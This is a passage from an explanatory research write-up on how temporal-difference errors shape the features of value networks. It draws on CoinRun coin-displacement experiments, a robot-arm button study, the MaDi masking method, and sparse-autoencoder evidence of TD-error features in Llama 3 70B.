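The same experimenters trained agents on *CoinRun* levels with the coin always at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin placed at random. The agents usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. But the critic might still have assigned a high value to the coin.

Moving the coin makes it possible to separate networks that look identical in training. For a rise in value of 2 percentage points at the end of a level, three such networks would respond as follows:

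| Effect of the coin and the wall | Both visible | Coin only | Wall only |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 and +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| +3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |

Value attribution had given the coin a positive effect on ordinary levels, but this effect generally disappeared on levels where the coin had been moved. The experimenters also tracked the predicted value through one whole episode. It may have risen slightly near the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall on the right. The second of the three networks in the table is the closest match.

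The experimenters then repeated the grouping of hidden channels that had produced a clear coin feature on ordinary levels. This time coins appeared in several groups, some of which also contained buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network seemed sensitive to the coin in some way, but its response depended on the surroundings.

A researcher from the team that first analysed *CoinRun* agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level, but raised several objections to the analysis of the network:

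- The network had trained on the original *CoinRun*, while the new levels came from the slightly different Procgen version. The test therefore changed more than the position of the coin.
- The experimenters had used the new levels both to choose the feature directions and to calculate their effect on the value. The original coin direction might still have had an effect, but one too small for the method to select it. Choosing the directions on ordinary levels and measuring them on the new ones would test this.
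- A smaller effect could mean that the early layers no longer detected the coin, or that the later layers gave the detection less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture of the two.
- The pictures used to label a feature show its most extreme examples. A feature that responds only slightly to coins can still have coins in most of those pictures.

These objections leave it unclear what happened to the coin feature inside the network. They apply less to the rise in value near the wall, which did not depend on choosing feature directions. That evidence covers only one episode, though, and the critic might have been responding to the layout around the wall, which also marks the end of a level.

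The TD-error account correctly identifies the end of the level as an important state, but knowing which states had large errors would still not have revealed which features the predicted value there depended on. That value seems to have depended more on the wall, or something near it, than on the object that gave the reward.

### Separating the cues during training

If two cues sometimes appear apart in training, the errors can change their weights by different amounts. In the small model above, suppose the coin appears once without the wall and still earns a reward of 1. The network predicts a = 0.6, so the error is 0.4, and the update raises a without changing b. The next time both appear, the prediction is too high, and the correction lowers both weights equally. Repeating this moves the weights towards a = 1 and b = 0.

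A few such cases may be enough to change an agent's behaviour. The coin experiment also included agents trained with the coin placed at random in some levels. When only 2% of levels were changed, agents missed the coin and went to the end about a third as often as when none were.

Beylier and colleagues found a related effect in a simulated arm that had to press one of four buttons. When the buttons stayed in place, the PPO agent could find them from its joint angles, without looking at them. The researchers then trained other agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random. They compared ten agents from each group using relevance maps, which explain the agents' muscle commands rather than their value estimates. The buttons had a significantly larger share of the relevance in the agents trained with moving buttons. A gradient-based measure differed in the same direction, but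 not conclusively. The agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, scoring about −5 on average compared with 76, so some of the difference may reflect incomplete learning.

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how errors and variety work together. It adds a small network, the Masker, in front of an actor and critic. The Masker multiplies each pixel's brightness by a number it computes between 0 and 1, where 0 turns the pixel black. It has no labels showing which pixels matter and learns only from the critic's loss, as does the encoder that the actor and critic share. If TD error were enough to make a network ignore irrelevant inputs, the Masker should learn to hide the background.

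The researchers trained agents on six simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, then tested them with videos playing behind the scene. Some of the agents also trained on screens blended with random photographs. The average scores, from five runs per task, were:

| | Ordinary training screens | With screens blended with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No Masker | 175 | 481 |
| Masker | 183 | 664 |

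On ordinary screens, the Masker helped on three tasks and hurt on three. With the photographs, it helped on five of the six. The largest gain was on catching a ball in a cup, a task with rare rewards, where the score rose from 327 to 758.

Grooten and colleagues offer an explanation that fits these numbers. When a background never changes, a critic that responds to it can still predict accurately, so hiding the background would do little to reduce the loss. Blending in photographs changes the background each time the critic trains on the same situation, but not the correct value. Any response to the background then causes errors, which the Masker can reduce by darkening those pixels. Darkening pixels that the critic needs would increase the errors.

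This supports the idea from the *CoinRun* experiments that variety works by making accidental cues produce errors. The comparison doesn't establish exactly which pixels the critic used, because it measures scores and the researchers show the masks only as examples. It also doesn't show that the errors have to be TD errors, since a Monte Carlo critic would make similar mistakes when the background changed.

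### Representing TD errors and being shaped by them

A network can also contain features that encode TD errors, but features can be learned from TD errors without encoding them. In an ordinary critic, the training program calculates the error outside the network and uses it to change the weights. The critic normally can't calculate the error itself, because its input includes the current state but not the next reward or the next state.

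Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. They described simple tasks to it in words and listed its past choices and rewards. The model's choices improved during each session, although its weights stayed fixed.

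The researchers looked for TD errors inside the model using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a small number of active features. They compared these features with the errors of a separate Q-learning program. In a task with two choices per episode, the best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the error, so it accounted for about a third of the error's variation. Setting this feature to zero made the model's choices significantly worse and less like those of a Q-learner. Setting the feature with the weakest correlation in the same layer to zero did not make the choices less like a Q-learner's.

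In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent on a five-by-five grid. Removing four features that had correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD error made the predictions much less accurate. Removing weakly correlated features from the same layers had very little effect.

These interventions are good evidence that the model used something close to a TD error while solving the tasks. They are not evidence about whether TD training produces such features, because the model was trained on next-token prediction. Likewise, failing to find a TD-error feature in a game-playing critic would not be evidence against the view that TD errors shaped its other features.

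Demircan and colleagues also gave the model a task without rewards, in which it observed a random walk among 15 connected places and had to predict the next place. After about 100 steps, its predictions were nearly as accurate as the task allowed. Its internal activations came to reflect which places were connected, and they correlated strongly with the successor representation, a table of how often the agent is expected to visit each place in the future. Features that reflect an environment's transitions can therefore appear in a network whose weights were never trained on TD errors.
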